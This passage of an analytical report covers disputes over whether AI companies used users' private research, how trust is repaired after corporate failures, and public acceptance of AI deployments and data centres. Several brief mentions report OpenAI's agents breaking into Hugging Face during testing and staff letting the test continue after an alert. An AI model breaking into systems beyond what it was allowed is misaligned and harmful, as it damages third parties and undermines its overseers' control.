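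The next evening OpenAI was more definite. It told *The New York Times* that nothing Buckmaster had typed into Codex in the previous two months could have influenced the system "in any way, including training". The two statements are compatible because only the second has a time limit. Those two months include the breakthrough of August 15, so the denial covers what was probably the most valuable material. It does not cover the earlier drafts or mention Alpöge's prompts.

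OpenAI could have reached its result without Buckmaster and Alpöge's data. It admits that it began on September 1 because of a rumour that others had solved two of the prize problems, and that it later realised the rumour was about them. Willison suggests that knowing a solution exists may now be enough to make a company spend millions of dollars looking for one. The official problem also has versions with an outside force. OpenAI says it gave every version to separate groups of agents that could search a stored copy of the internet, so the agents could have found Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work themselves. OpenAI adds that its proofs differ significantly from Buckmaster and Alpöge's, and that its agents solved the Euler problem without an outside force.

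These points make an innocent explanation plausible, though they do not exclude a small contribution from training. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that no evidence proves the private work trained the model. But Joseph Perla, who runs the software company TrustedRouter, told Axios that reading users' chats and copying their ideas is "what all the labs do every day". The Smithsonian article quotes this without supporting evidence, but anyone who already believes it can easily read OpenAI's "cannot rule out" as a confession.

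### The Copenhagen team and Anthropic

Two weeks later, Anthropic faced similar questions. On September 23 it announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an unusual system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system combines a known type of enzyme, which copies RNA into DNA, with a partner gene and a long series of evenly spaced DNA repeats. The repeats resemble part of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes. The new system's function is unknown, and nobody has shown that it can edit anything.

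A Copenhagen University team had already spent four years on the same enzymes and had known about the repeats for more than a year, according to one of its members, the computational biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre. The team had not published its findings. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), which summarises reporting by *The New York Times*, the team regularly used Anthropic's models to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared unpublished information with Claude. Mestre was concerned that Anthropic had trained later models on it.

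In an interview with CNN, summarised in Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), he called Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding" as his own. But he did not allege that the company had deliberately taken his work, and said he could not demonstrate that it had. He thought it more plausible that the search had relied on more existing knowledge and human guidance than Anthropic's description of an autonomous discovery implied.

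Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. The first point does not address Mestre's concern, since the work was unpublished. The other two do, and they are broader than OpenAI's denial because they have no time limit. They also go further than Anthropic's terms require, since the terms permit training on many consumers' chats. It would help to know which versions of Claude the statement covers, and whether "transcripts" includes chats that the company has stripped of names or rewritten.

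Anthropic has published some evidence of how the search worked. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report that session records show Claude examining the DNA directly and recognising the odd repeats. They also link this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This is better evidence than a bare denial, and it suggests that Claude did not simply recall a description of the system. But all six authors work for Anthropic, and a record of the search cannot show whether something in training had made Claude more likely to find this family of enzymes interesting.

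As with Navier–Stokes, the resemblance has possible explanations that don't involve anyone's chats. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, said "many of us know about these systems", and Anthropic's chief executive acknowledged that a Stanford team had earlier found something similar in some ways. Anyone could also have noticed the repeats in public data. Mestre's suspicion is understandable given what his team had shared, but the resemblance alone is weak evidence that Anthropic used it.

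Mestre said he was stopping all use of Claude despite the denial, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), which relays reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. One scientist's decision is not evidence of public opinion, but it is a clear case of someone withdrawing trust from a company whose product he found useful. He didn't need to be sure that Anthropic had misused his work to decide that the risk was no longer worth taking.

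### Why outsiders cannot check the denials

A company that had used a customer's ideas would probably deny it in much the same words as a company that had not, so a denial should hardly change anyone's opinion. These denials do have some weight, because a false one could bring legal trouble, especially while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating both companies that made them. But nobody outside the companies can check the denials against the records.

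Comparing results does little to show whether a model benefited from someone's draft. Two teams may produce similar work because they read the same papers, heard the same rumour or looked at the same data. A model could also benefit from a draft and still produce a different proof, so OpenAI's point that its proofs differ from the pair's does not settle the question. In Mestre's case, Recul notes that outsiders cannot properly compare the two findings while his work remains unpublished.

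Outsiders can run some tests for whether a model was trained on a particular text. Researchers can check whether the model predicts the text unusually well, which may mean that it saw the text in training. This method is often unreliable for large models, and it requires access to the model, which OpenAI had not released in this case. A user could also plant an invented phrase in a draft and later see whether a new model repeats it. Repetition would be strong evidence that the model was trained on the draft, but a model that doesn't repeat the phrase may still have learned the ideas around it.

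OpenAI offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all the prompts it had used, and later offered to show them the proof. The prompts would show what its staff asked for that week, but not what the model had already learned. Buckmaster also had reason to want more than selected material. He says OpenAI first showed him a prompt and told him that the model had received only the problem statement. During the same call, he learned that a whole team had been involved and had first given the model easier problems.

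Better evidence exists, but it is inside the companies. The table matches common assurances with the records that could test them.

| Assurance | Evidence that could test it | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody looked up the user's data | Complete logs of every person and program that opened it, which staff cannot alter | Copies kept outside the logged system |
| The model did not train on the user's chats | Records of all training data, searched for passages from the chats | Summaries, ratings or rewritten text derived from them |
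| The agents found the result themselves | Every prompt and a full record of the agents' work | What the model had learned in earlier training |
| The company deletes chats on schedule | Tests with dummy accounts and an inspection of backups | Chats held back for legal or security reasons |

Access logs would be enough to test Anthropic's claim that its biologists could not see users' chats. To answer Buckmaster's question about training, an investigator would need the training records, because a company can train a model on his conversations without anyone opening them. Those records would also have to cover any earlier models whose output OpenAI used to train the new one.

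The company cannot simply publish these records, because they contain trade secrets and other people's conversations. An independent auditor could examine them in confidence and publish only the conclusion. The auditor would need to choose which records to inspect, since a company that selects them could leave out the damaging ones. Buckmaster, Alpöge and Mestre could help by agreeing to the search and supplying their drafts as search terms.

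When a company deletes old chats, it protects its users' privacy but may also destroy the evidence of how it used those chats. It could reduce this conflict by deleting the chats but keeping a record of which accounts' data went into each training run, though even that record would reveal something about the users.

Cost is another obstacle. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to review 50 petabytes of records for unintended activity by its agents. A search for one research project's drafts should be much narrower, if the company has kept its training data in a searchable form. The search could establish whether the drafts themselves were in the training data, which Buckmaster says he asked OpenAI twice, but it could not prove that a user's work had no influence on a model.

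## What restores trust after a failure?

Apologising works better than denial after a mistake, but denying a charge of dishonesty can restore more trust than apologising for it, at least until someone proves the charge. Neither response usually repairs all the damage, and apologies become less effective each time the failure recurs. Sustained good behaviour does more to restore trust, as do commitments that would seriously harm the company if it failed again.

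### Apology or denial?

Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, asked 200 students to imagine that they were hiring a senior tax accountant. They watched a job interview in which the recruiter said the applicant had been accused, in her last job, of filing a tax return that understated a client's income. Half were told she was accused of doing it because she didn't know the tax rules well enough, and half that she was accused of doing it on purpose. She then either apologised and said it would not happen again, or denied responsibility and blamed office politics.

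The table gives average ratings on a seven-point scale. The "before" and "after" columns come from a separate group of 71 students, who rated the applicant before and after the accusation but never heard her reply.

| Accusation and rating | Before accusation | After accusation | After apology | After denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake: her competence | 5.64 | 2.68 | 4.56 | 4.46 |
| Mistake: her integrity | 5.32 | 3.51 | 5.32 | 4.27 |
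| Deliberate: her integrity | 5.11 | 2.14 | 2.73 | 4.39 |
| Deliberate: willingness to hire her | 4.84 | 2.00 | 3.57 | 4.45 |

When the applicant apologised for a mistake, students thought she was as honest as before, but hardly more competent than if she had denied making it. An AI company that apologises for a break-in might likewise persuade people that it is honest, but not that it can control its models.

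Kim and colleagues attribute the results to how people judge character. Most people accept that a skilled accountant sometimes makes errors, so admitting one does little harm. But they think an honest accountant would never cheat, so a single confession of cheating is enough to condemn her.

In a second experiment, 444 students also read a ruling by the state accountancy board that she was guilty or innocent. When the board found her guilty of deliberate misreporting, her integrity rating was about the same whether she had apologised (2.63) or denied it (2.72). When she had falsely denied making a mistake, her rating was 2.62, about as low as when she had apologised for deliberate misreporting.

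A guilty company accused of dishonesty may do better to deny the charge than to apologize, but only if the truth is unlikely to come out. In the two experiments, the hiring rating for denial was 4.45 if the truth stayed unknown and 2.82 if it came out, while the ratings for apology were 3.57 and 4.07. Based on those ratings, apology becomes the better choice once the chance of exposure passes roughly 40%. Subpoenas, whistleblowers and lawsuits all raise that chance for AI companies.

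Refusing to comment works poorly after both kinds of failure. Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007), in *Silence Speaks Volumes*, tested this in two laboratory studies with participants from two countries. Unlike an apology, silence leaves the question of guilt open, but it also gives no sign that anything will change. These results don't fit well with standard advice to companies. Fuoli et al. note that crisis communication researchers have generally regarded apology as the best strategy.

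### Why lies do lasting damage

Kim and colleagues measured trust once, after a single reply. In *Promises and lies* (2006), Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow tracked it over seven rounds of a game with 262 people, nearly all aged 19 to 22. In each round, a participant could keep $6 or pass it to a partner. Passing tripled the money to $18, and the partner then chose how much to return.

The researchers had scripted the partner to return nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in every later round. Half the participants received false promises before the first two rounds, such as "I'll really return $12 this time". Before the third round, some received an apology, some a promise to return $9 every time, some both and some neither.

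When the partner had been selfish but had not lied, a promise raised the share of people who passed their money in round three by 58 percentage points. By round six the advantage had fallen to 7 points and was no longer statistically significant, because people who had received no promise had seen the same fair behaviour and caught up. An apology without a promise made no significant difference at any stage.

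The effect of lies lasted much longer. Among people who received no later message, those whose partner had lied were 36 percentage points less likely to pass their money in round six than those whose partner had not, although both groups had seen their partner behave identically. A promise from a partner who had already lied made people only about 7 points more likely to pass their money in round three.

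Lying paid only at first. In the first two rounds, a lying partner would have earned $12.10 a round on average, compared with $8.53 for a selfish partner who kept quiet. Over the next four rounds, the liar would have averaged $3.95 a round and the quiet partner $6.48. The liar's early gain of about $7 was gone after three rounds of fair play.

Trust was easier to recover in the game than it often is in life, because participants who kept their money still learned what their partner would have returned. Good behaviour can restore trust only if people find out about it, and someone who stops using ChatGPT learns little about whether OpenAI has improved.

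### Disclosing a failure first

Researchers call it "stealing thunder" when an organisation reveals its own failure before anyone else does. Lawyers have long used the tactic, and in mock-jury experiments in the early 1990s, damaging evidence hurt a side less if its own lawyer raised it first. In 2005, Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen reported that people similarly found an organisation more credible if it had broken the news of a crisis itself.

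When a company discloses a failure that outsiders would probably never have discovered, it makes a favourable impression and also gives people more reason to believe that it had no failures in the years when it reported none.

By this reasoning, OpenAI deserves only partial credit for naming its models in July, because Hugging Face had already disclosed the break-in. It deserves more credit for admitting in August that its staff had let the test continue after an alert, because few outsiders could have known this.

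It is less clear that disclosure helps after dishonesty. The applicant who admitted deliberate misreporting did badly, but she confessed only after someone accused her. People might judge a voluntary confession less harshly, or they might just learn of a lie that would otherwise have stayed secret.

### Repairing a whole organisation

Gillespie and Dietz argue in *Trust Repair After an Organization-Level Failure* that advice drawn from experiments on pairs of people does not transfer easily to organisations. This is because a job applicant knows what she did and can only talk about it, while a large company may not know at first why it failed but can replace managers, change what it rewards and let inspectors in.

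They recommend four stages. The organisation should quickly acknowledge the failure, express regret and stop any known danger. It should then investigate the causes across the whole organisation, carry out reforms that match the findings, and check whether the reforms worked. A shorter version in Reuters Events gives the first stage 24 to 72 hours and suggests delaying a full apology until responsibility is clear.

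The investigation matters because the most obvious cause is often only one of several. BP at first attributed a fatal fire at its Texas City refinery in 2005 to mistakes by individual employees. Official investigators found management lapses, inadequate maintenance, poor training and unclear responsibilities, most of which would have remained if BP had only dismissed a few operators.

Gillespie and Dietz distinguish between measures that prevent bad conduct, such as new controls and penalties, and measures that display good conduct, such as apologies and compensation. They expect controls to matter more after an integrity failure, because a dishonest organisation can easily behave well for a while. They also think the parts of an organisation must be consistent with each other. For example, a safety pledge would convince few employees if managers kept promoting whoever released models fastest.

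They reject denial, but their theory covers only failures for which the organisation is at least partly responsible. Denial loses most of its benefit once people know of that responsibility, so rejecting it here need not contradict Kim and colleagues.

Gillespie and Dietz propose this theory without testing it, and it concerns employees, who know far more about their company than the public does. One of its less certain claims is that people will reward voluntary openness enough to offset whatever the investigation uncovers. Gillespie and Dietz admit that a frank report may lower trust in the short term. *Organizational reintegration and trust repair after an integrity violation*, by Gillespie, Dietz and Lockey, is a later study of a British utility company after a scandal over fraud and manipulated data. The case offers lessons about open investigations, apologies, penance and reform, but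 because it covers a single company that tried several remedies at once, it cannot show which of them worked.

### Why apologies wear out

The largest test of apologies, *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies* (Halperin, Ho and colleagues, 2019), followed 1.5 million Uber customers for 84 days after a trip that arrived later than estimated, generally by at least 10 to 15 minutes. Uber emailed some of them an apology, some a $5 coupon, some both, and some nothing. Three of the four researchers worked for Uber at the time.

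Customers who had a very late trip spent 5 to 10% less with the company afterwards than similar customers whose trip was on time. An apology in words alone did not measurably raise spending, and after three months it had slightly lowered it. A coupon raised spending by about 1.5% over the following week in most versions, even after the researchers subtracted the discount. Customers opened only about 30% of the emails, so many never read the apology, and the experiment may understate its effect.

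Uber apologised again to some customers who had a second or third late trip. A second apology with a coupon made no significant difference. Customers who received a third apology with a coupon spent less than those who also had three late trips but received only two apologies.

Halperin and colleagues argue that an apology implies a promise to do better, so another late trip after an apology is also a broken promise. What began as a competence failure then starts to look like an integrity failure. Consistent with this, when the email explicitly promised improvement, the coupon's benefit had disappeared after three months.

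Repeated failure weakens the other remedies too. If a company is caught in one false denial, few people will believe its next one, much as the lying partner's later promise had little effect. Disclosure shows candour the first time, but by the fifth time people may wonder why the company keeps having things to disclose. A new failure also ends any run of good behaviour, and the company must start again with a more suspicious public.

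Late rides are much less serious than a break-in, and a customer's spending depends on price and convenience as well as trust. Still, AI companies have good reason to be careful about promising that an incident will never happen again, because several people in the industry doubt that developers can prevent all such behaviour.

### Costly signals

An apology does little to distinguish a careful company from a careless one, because either can apologise easily. A costly signal is a commitment that a careful company can sustain but a careless one would find too burdensome to imitate.

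Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a careless company has a 60% chance of a publicised failure each year and a careful one has a 20% chance. A company could pledge to pay $100 million to an independent fund after each failure. The pledge would cost a careful company an average of $20 million a year and a careless one $60 million. If regaining the public's trust is worth $40 million a year, only the careful company gains by making the pledge, so the public has good reason to trust a company that makes it.

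In this example, the pledge separates the careful company from the careless one only if it is between about $67 million and $200 million. At $50 million, the careless company would expect to pay $30 million a year and would sign too. At $300 million, even the careful company would expect to pay $60 million a year, so neither would sign.

Economists call such a pledge hostage posting, because the company hands over something it will lose if it behaves badly. *Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub, 2009) explains that such a pledge can also change behaviour. In the earlier spillover example, a $30 million precaution was a bad investment because it saved the company only $20 million a year. If each failure also cost the company a $100 million pledge, the precaution would save it $40 million a year and be worth buying.

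In experiments reported in *Restoring trustworthiness after adverse events* (Nakayachi and Watabe, 2005), people placed more trust in organisations that had caused an incident if the organisations volunteered for monitoring and penalties. The same measures did not have this effect when someone else imposed them. This makes sense, because if every company must accept inspections, accepting them is no evidence that a particular company is careful. Compulsory inspections may still make companies safer, and people can rely on the inspectors without trusting the company.

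A very small cost is probably not a signal. Imada et al. (2023) found that adding a trivial sum to an apology made it neither more nor less effective. Uber's $5 was not trivial to its customers, who spent about $45 in an average week. An AI company that spends millions of dollars on a single mathematics problem would have to put up far more than that for the cost to be a meaningful signal.

A pledge can also backfire if the company pays only for failures that become public, because it then has a new reason to hide them. The penalty for a concealed failure must be much larger than the penalty for a disclosed one, and someone outside the company must be able to look for concealment.

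### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island, the companies that ran American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. They had learned that they were, as the political scientist Joseph Rees later put it, "hostages of each other": an accident at one company's plant could ruin the others' business.

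INPO sends a team to each plant roughly every two years, including experienced staff from other operators. INPO grades the plant and shares the grades with the industry's chief executives, so an executive whose plant is badly run is embarrassed in front of peers whose businesses it endangers. The industry's insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums, so careless operators pay more.

American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and 88% in 2000, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer. These improvements were not all due to INPO, because the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, tightened its rules after the accident, and operators had strong commercial reasons to keep their plants running.

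Peer pressure also had limits. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the plant's owner did not fix the problems. In 1987 the regulator shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's harsh judgement of the company's management helped to force out its top executives only after the shutdown. An industry body seems to work best when a regulator with legal powers backs it.

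The effect on public trust is much harder to find. Opposition to new nuclear plants grew during the 1980s, when INPO was already operating, though the 1986 Chernobyl disaster was partly responsible. In Gallup's polls, support for nuclear power fell from 62% in 2010 to 44% in 2016, although no American plant had a serious accident in that period. The 2011 Fukushima disaster and falling energy prices may explain the drop better than anything American operators did. Support for nuclear power is also not the same as trust in the companies that run the plants.

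The effect was probably weak in part because INPO keeps its plant reports confidential. Confidentiality encourages operators to speak frankly to inspectors, but it also prevents the public from seeing the improvement. The people in Slovic's survey gave the most credit to a local board that could close the plant, whereas INPO is not local and cannot close plants. The case is good evidence that companies can make each other more trustworthy, but it gives little reason to expect the public to notice.

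### The recovery of Tylenol

Johnson & Johnson had a better result with the public. In 1982 someone put cyanide into capsules of its painkiller Tylenol in shops around Chicago, and seven people died. The company recalled about 31 million bottles at a cost of more than $100 million, then brought the product back in packaging that showed whether anyone had opened it. Tylenol's share of the American market for such painkillers fell from about 35% to about 8%, then recovered to around 30% within a year.

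These sales are better evidence of trust than continued use of ChatGPT, because customers could choose rival painkillers from the same shelf and no employer required them to use Tylenol. The recall was expensive, and the new seal addressed how the poisoner had reached the capsules. Customers could also check the seal themselves every time they bought a bottle.

Despite the seal, a woman in New York State died in 1986 after taking a poisoned Tylenol capsule. Johnson & Johnson then stopped selling the capsules over the counter, although they were popular, and offered tablets that were harder to tamper with. If the company had only apologized again and kept the same packaging, it would probably have convinced few people.

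But Johnson & Johnson was the victim of a crime, and the public largely saw it that way. It also advertised heavily and gave away coupons, so the recall and the seal cannot explain the whole recovery. An AI company whose own staff ignored warnings should expect a harder time regaining trust, and its customers have nothing as simple as a seal to inspect.

### Four criteria for a credible remedy

The experiments and cases suggest that a credible remedy fits the cause of the failure, requires the company to give something up, lets outsiders check it, and lasts.

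A remedy fits the cause if it would have prevented the failure or made it much less likely. Better test environments address a break-in, but not deception by the company. The experiments only indirectly support matching remedies to causes, by showing that the best verbal response depends on whether people see the failure as a lapse of skill or of honesty. The direct evidence comes from cases such as Texas City and Tylenol.

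Actions that cost the company something have the best experimental support. Nakayachi and Watabe tested voluntary penalties, and the Uber experiment measured what people did with their own money. The Tylenol case is consistent with both. The cost must also be one that a careless company wouldn't accept, which rules out most apologies and small donations.

The evidence for outside checks is more mixed. Nakayachi and Watabe's volunteers accepted monitoring and penalties together, so their result does not show what monitoring achieves alone. Schweitzer and colleagues let every participant see the partner's fair behaviour, so their result shows that trust can recover when people have that information, but not what happens without it. The contrast between Tylenol's visible seal and INPO's confidential reports is consistent with the idea that people need to see such evidence, though the two cases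 differ in many other ways.

The evidence suggests that a remedy must last. In the game, trust recovered over several rounds of fair play, and Uber's coupons stopped working when the late trips continued. No experiment here ran for longer than three months. Among the cases here, only the nuclear industry kept up a remedy for decades, continuing inspections long after the accident had left the news.

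A voluntary commitment is better evidence of a company's character than a legal duty, but it doesn't last as long because the company can usually withdraw it when it becomes inconvenient. A company could get some of both advantages by volunteering for a binding contract that it cannot cancel on its own.

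## Must trust be earned before large deployments go ahead?

Someone who dislikes ChatGPT can stop using it, but a benefits claimant cannot easily avoid an AI agent that handles their claim, and a resident cannot avoid a data centre next door. Some writers argue that companies should earn trust before large deployments like these, instead of trying to repair it afterwards. Their argument has four premises:

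1. Large deployments impose risks on people who did not choose them.
2. An organisation that imposes such risks needs those people's acceptance as well as legal permission.
3. People can reasonably accept the risks only if they have evidence that the organisation is trustworthy.
4. The evidence must come before the deployment, because large deployments are hard to reverse.

The usual conclusion is that the public must trust an organisation before it goes ahead. One premise is that a project needs public acceptance, which could mean that a project without acceptance is wrong, or only that it will probably fail. Most of the evidence is about whether such projects fail.

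Candelon, Charme di Carlo and Mills, three consultants at Boston Consulting Group, made a strong version of the argument in *Society won't trust A.I. until business earns that trust* (2022), writing that companies must "earn a social license to use A.I. before they deploy the technology". Their main example was the apps that warned people of contact with someone who had Covid-19. The technology worked, but the apps failed in the United States because people did not trust companies and governments with data about their health and movements. People could refuse to install those apps, however, so the example is weak evidence about systems that nobody can refuse. The consultants also had a commercial interest, since some of the companies they mentioned were clients of their firm.

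Others make weaker claims. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) argues only that distrust slows the adoption of a technology and leads to calls for regulation. Just Capital's *The Public Wants to Believe in Corporate AI* concludes from a survey of 2,012 Americans that support for AI depends on whether companies show how they manage its risks. Respondents gave the highest priority to preventing harm and deception, keeping humans in charge and protecting personal data. The survey did not use a random sample. Just Capital also reviewed the public statements of 110 companies and found that only 16 mentioned preventing harm and deception, which suggests that companies rarely show how they manage AI's risks.

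### What is a social licence?

A social licence is public acceptance of an activity, beyond legal permission. *The social licence for data-intensive health research* traces the idea to the American sociologist Everett Hughes, who wrote in the 1950s about the approval that certain professions need from their communities. The idea later became common in mining, where a company with every permit could still face protests and expensive delays.

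Nobody issues a social licence, so it is hard to tell whether an organisation has one. *The social licence for research* (Carter, Laurie and Dixon-Woods, 2015) offers some conditions for medical research. People should get something back for what they contribute, nobody should exploit them, and the work should serve the public good. Not everyone has to agree, but reasonable citizens should be able to recognise both the decision and the way it was reached as defensible. A company could meet this standard and still have many opponents.

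### England's care.data programme

Carter and colleagues tried to explain why care.data failed. The programme was meant to collect data every month from family doctors' records in England. The data would help plan services and support research, and one stated aim was economic growth. A 2012 law authorised the collection, and doctors' practices had to send each patient's data unless the patient opted out.

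NHS England, which ran the care.data programme, sent leaflets to 26.5 million households. According to *Liminality and the Limits of Law in Health Research Regulation*, the leaflets did not directly mention care.data. Carter and colleagues add that they looked like junk mail, contained no opt-out form, and explained the benefits but not the risks. The body that would hold the data had acknowledged a small risk that someone could identify patients with rare diseases.

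Patients and doctors objected so strongly that NHS England suspended the programme in February 2014, within weeks of starting its campaign. NHS England (2014) conceded that patients needed more time to learn about the programme and their right to object. Almost a year later, NHS England had still collected no data from family doctors, and *Important information on data sharing opt out* (2015) described plans to test the programme in four regions first. NHS England closed the programme in 2016, after an independent review proposed a stronger system of consent.

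The failure of care.data is good evidence that a lawful project can fail for lack of acceptance, but weaker evidence that the public must first trust the organisation. The NHS's *Review of health and care data security and consent* found that people broadly did trust the health service with confidential data. They trusted their doctors to keep information private, but care.data required doctors to pass it on, sometimes for purposes that had little to do with treatment. Even a trusted organisation apparently has to make a separate case for each new use of people's data.

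### The Royal Free and DeepMind

While care.data was stalled, the Royal Free, a group of London hospitals, gave Google's AI company DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients. DeepMind was developing Streams, an app that alerts clinicians to acute kidney injury. The first version did not depend on AI, which DeepMind hoped to add later.

The hospital announced the app in February 2016 but did not say how much data it had shared. *Private by default* recounts how the journalist Hal Hodson revealed that the records went back five years and included HIV infections, drug overdoses and abortions. The hospital estimated that kidney injury affected only about one in six patients. *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms* (Powles and Hodson, 2017) reports that people first greeted the project with great enthusiasm, but it then suffered from a lack of openness. The hospital maintains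 that it shared the records only to test the app's safety, as Taylor and Wilson (2020) acknowledged in a correction to an article on the case.

The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, ruled in *Royal Free* (2017) that the hospital had broken the law and that patients "would not have reasonably expected" this use of their information. DeepMind had acted on the hospital's instructions, so the breach was not DeepMind's. But in *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned*, Suleyman and King (2017) admitted on DeepMind's behalf that it had been wrong to build Streams for clinicians without thinking of itself as accountable to patients.

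The case is evidence that deployments are hard to reverse. The regulator imposed no fine, and the law firm A&O Shearman notes that Streams could continue to use the data while the hospital corrected the problems. By then, nurses and doctors were using the app. Patients later brought a claim against Google for misusing their information, but the High Court dismissed it in 2023. The case does not show that legal permission is insufficient, because the hospital broke the law.

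The Royal Free's patients learned about the project from a journalist, and the timing of that news may have done as much damage as the project itself. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions about data centres, cites research on data sharing in which a backlash was more likely when communities learned too late that a company was involved.

### The data centre votes of November 2026

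On November 3, 2026, American voters decided 41 local measures on data centres, and according to Pandey, data centres lost in 40 of them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews of industrial projects. Ohio had 21 of the measures, as Trapnell (2026) reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. Several Ohio towns banned all data centres, and others banned those using more than 25 megawatts of power. One Wisconsin measure requires voters' approval for any development costing more than $450 million, which in effect makes the social licence a legal requirement.

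Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, reports that 77% of voters opposed data centres. But citizens, not officials, started more than half of the initiatives, so the votes probably took place where opposition was already well organised. The average American town might have voted less decisively. Some measures, including several in Illinois, were only advisory.

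Voters objected to much more than the conduct of AI companies. Trapnell lists the amount of electricity, water and land that data centres need, and the noise they make. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, adds energy bills and local control. Tax breaks also caused resentment. In *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026), a Texas organiser complained that the people closing rural schools were giving billions to data centres.

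Few opponents of AI data centres mention AI when pollsters ask for their reasons. In Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, 71% of Americans opposed having an AI data centre nearby, compared with 53% for a nuclear plant. Half of the opponents mentioned resource use. The blogger Andy Masley calculates that between 14% and 27% mentioned AI, depending on how much two of Gallup's categories overlap. Masley also points out that Americans like most of the companies that build the largest data centres, and don't object to Amazon's warehouses.

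Other observers think people who oppose data centres are really objecting to AI. In a poll by the consulting firm Milltown Partners, covered in Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026), only 8% of opponents knew of a data centre near their home. "What they oppose is AI," an analyst who tracks the protests told Fortune (2026). But people can worry about water and electricity bills without living near a data centre, especially after years of news stories about both. Opinion of data centres also worsened much faster than opinion of AI. *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that the share of Americans who thought data centres were mostly bad for the quality of life nearby rose from 30% in January to 49% in August. General concern about AI barely changed over the past year.

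The votes are therefore strong evidence that people will use a veto if they have one, but weak evidence that they did so because they distrust AI companies. A data centre uses just as much electricity when the company behind it is honest, so to win acceptance a developer may have to offer residents better terms as well as evidence of good character.

The Milltown poll partly supports the demand that evidence come first. More respondents supported a data centre near their home (38%) than opposed one (34%), yet 49% wanted a temporary halt to new construction and only 16% did not. Many people apparently could accept a data centre but want answers before anyone builds it. Milltown advises AI companies, and it found much less local opposition than Gallup did, perhaps because Gallup asked specifically about AI data centres.

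### The case against waiting

Trust often follows use, so it may be unreasonable to demand it in advance. Brookings observed that Americans increasingly want a track record of safety before they embrace certain technologies, but a technology has no track record until people use it. In Schweitzer and colleagues' money game, people regained trust by watching their partner behave fairly, which they could not have done if the partner had been barred from playing until they trusted them.

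Some faults also appear only after many uses. If an AI agent handles 1,000 cases without a serious failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, the agent would need to handle about 30,000 cases without a serious failure.

This is a good reply to demands for complete evidence before deployment, but it does not justify launching to everyone at once. In a large service, 30,000 cases may be a small share of the total. Exposure does not always build trust. Axios reports a Pew finding that living near an existing or planned data centre had little effect on people's views of data centres.

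Delay also withholds benefits, which the argument for waiting leaves out. Suleyman and King began their account of the Royal Free affair by saying that dozens of people would die preventably in British hospitals that day because staff had missed the warning signs of conditions such as kidney injury. Nurses had told them that the Streams app saved up to two hours a day. If an app like this works, patients who have to wait for it bear a risk they did not choose, as do patients whose records a hospital shares without asking.

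The benefits of Streams were less certain than Suleyman and King implied. *Implementation of a Digitally Enabled Care Pathway (Part 1)*, an evaluation of the app, notes that an earlier study had found only limited effects on patients who arrived at the emergency department with kidney injury. The hospital could also have moved quickly while being open with patients. The Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, called the shortcomings "avoidable", according to The Irish Times' *UK health authority broke law in giving patient data to Google DeepMind*. Informing patients would probably have taken much less time than the year-long investigation that followed.

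Launching too quickly can also cause delay, as care.data showed. In an invented example, a service would run for 60 months if it launched today, but has a 30% chance of collapsing immediately because of public opposition, so it would provide 42 months of service on average. If six months of consultation shortened the run to 54 months but cut the chance of collapse to 10%, the average would rise to 48.6 months. But if the chance of collapse was only 12% to begin with, an immediate launch would provide 52.8 months on average, and the same reduction to 10% would not make up for the six months lost to consultation. This calculation leaves out any harm the service does while it runs.

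Another reply is that people use products from companies they distrust, so acceptance cannot depend on evidence of trustworthiness. Many Americans use AI for research while doubting its results. But someone who chooses to ask ChatGPT a question has not agreed to let an AI agent decide their benefit claim.

The reply is more convincing when something other than trust protects people. Someone who distrusts an AI company might accept its product if they could easily appeal against a bad decision. The premise about evidence is therefore too narrow, because people need evidence either that the organisation is trustworthy or that they will be safe even if it isn't.

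A trust requirement could also reward publicity over safety. If a government had required net trust of at least +5 for large deployments, OpenAI would have passed in the spring of 2026 with +9, a few months before its models broke into Hugging Face. A company that disclosed a dangerous fault might fall below a threshold it would have met by hiding the fault. A careful new company could fail just because few people had heard of it.

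None of the writers above proposes a numerical threshold, but any rule based on public feeling would create similar incentives. Carter and colleagues warn against publicity campaigns that try to "capture" the public by persuading people to accept a decision that experts have already made. Such campaigns do not always work. Ruddock reports that a group linked to the AI industry spent heavily in Ohio, where data centres then lost a series of local votes. But a company has little reason to stop trying if its product's approval depends on public trust.

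Finally, distrust may be the right response to a company that ignores warnings or breaks its promises. That is a reason not to treat low trust as the problem to solve, but the company could still be made to wait before large deployments, and it might have to wait forever if it never becomes trustworthy.

### Does "shown to be trustworthy" save the argument?

O'Neill's distinction between trust and trustworthiness suggests a better conclusion, that an organisation must be shown to be trustworthy before it goes ahead, whether or not the public trusts it. The table shows how far this revised conclusion answers each reply.

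| Reply | What it attacks | Does the change answer it? |
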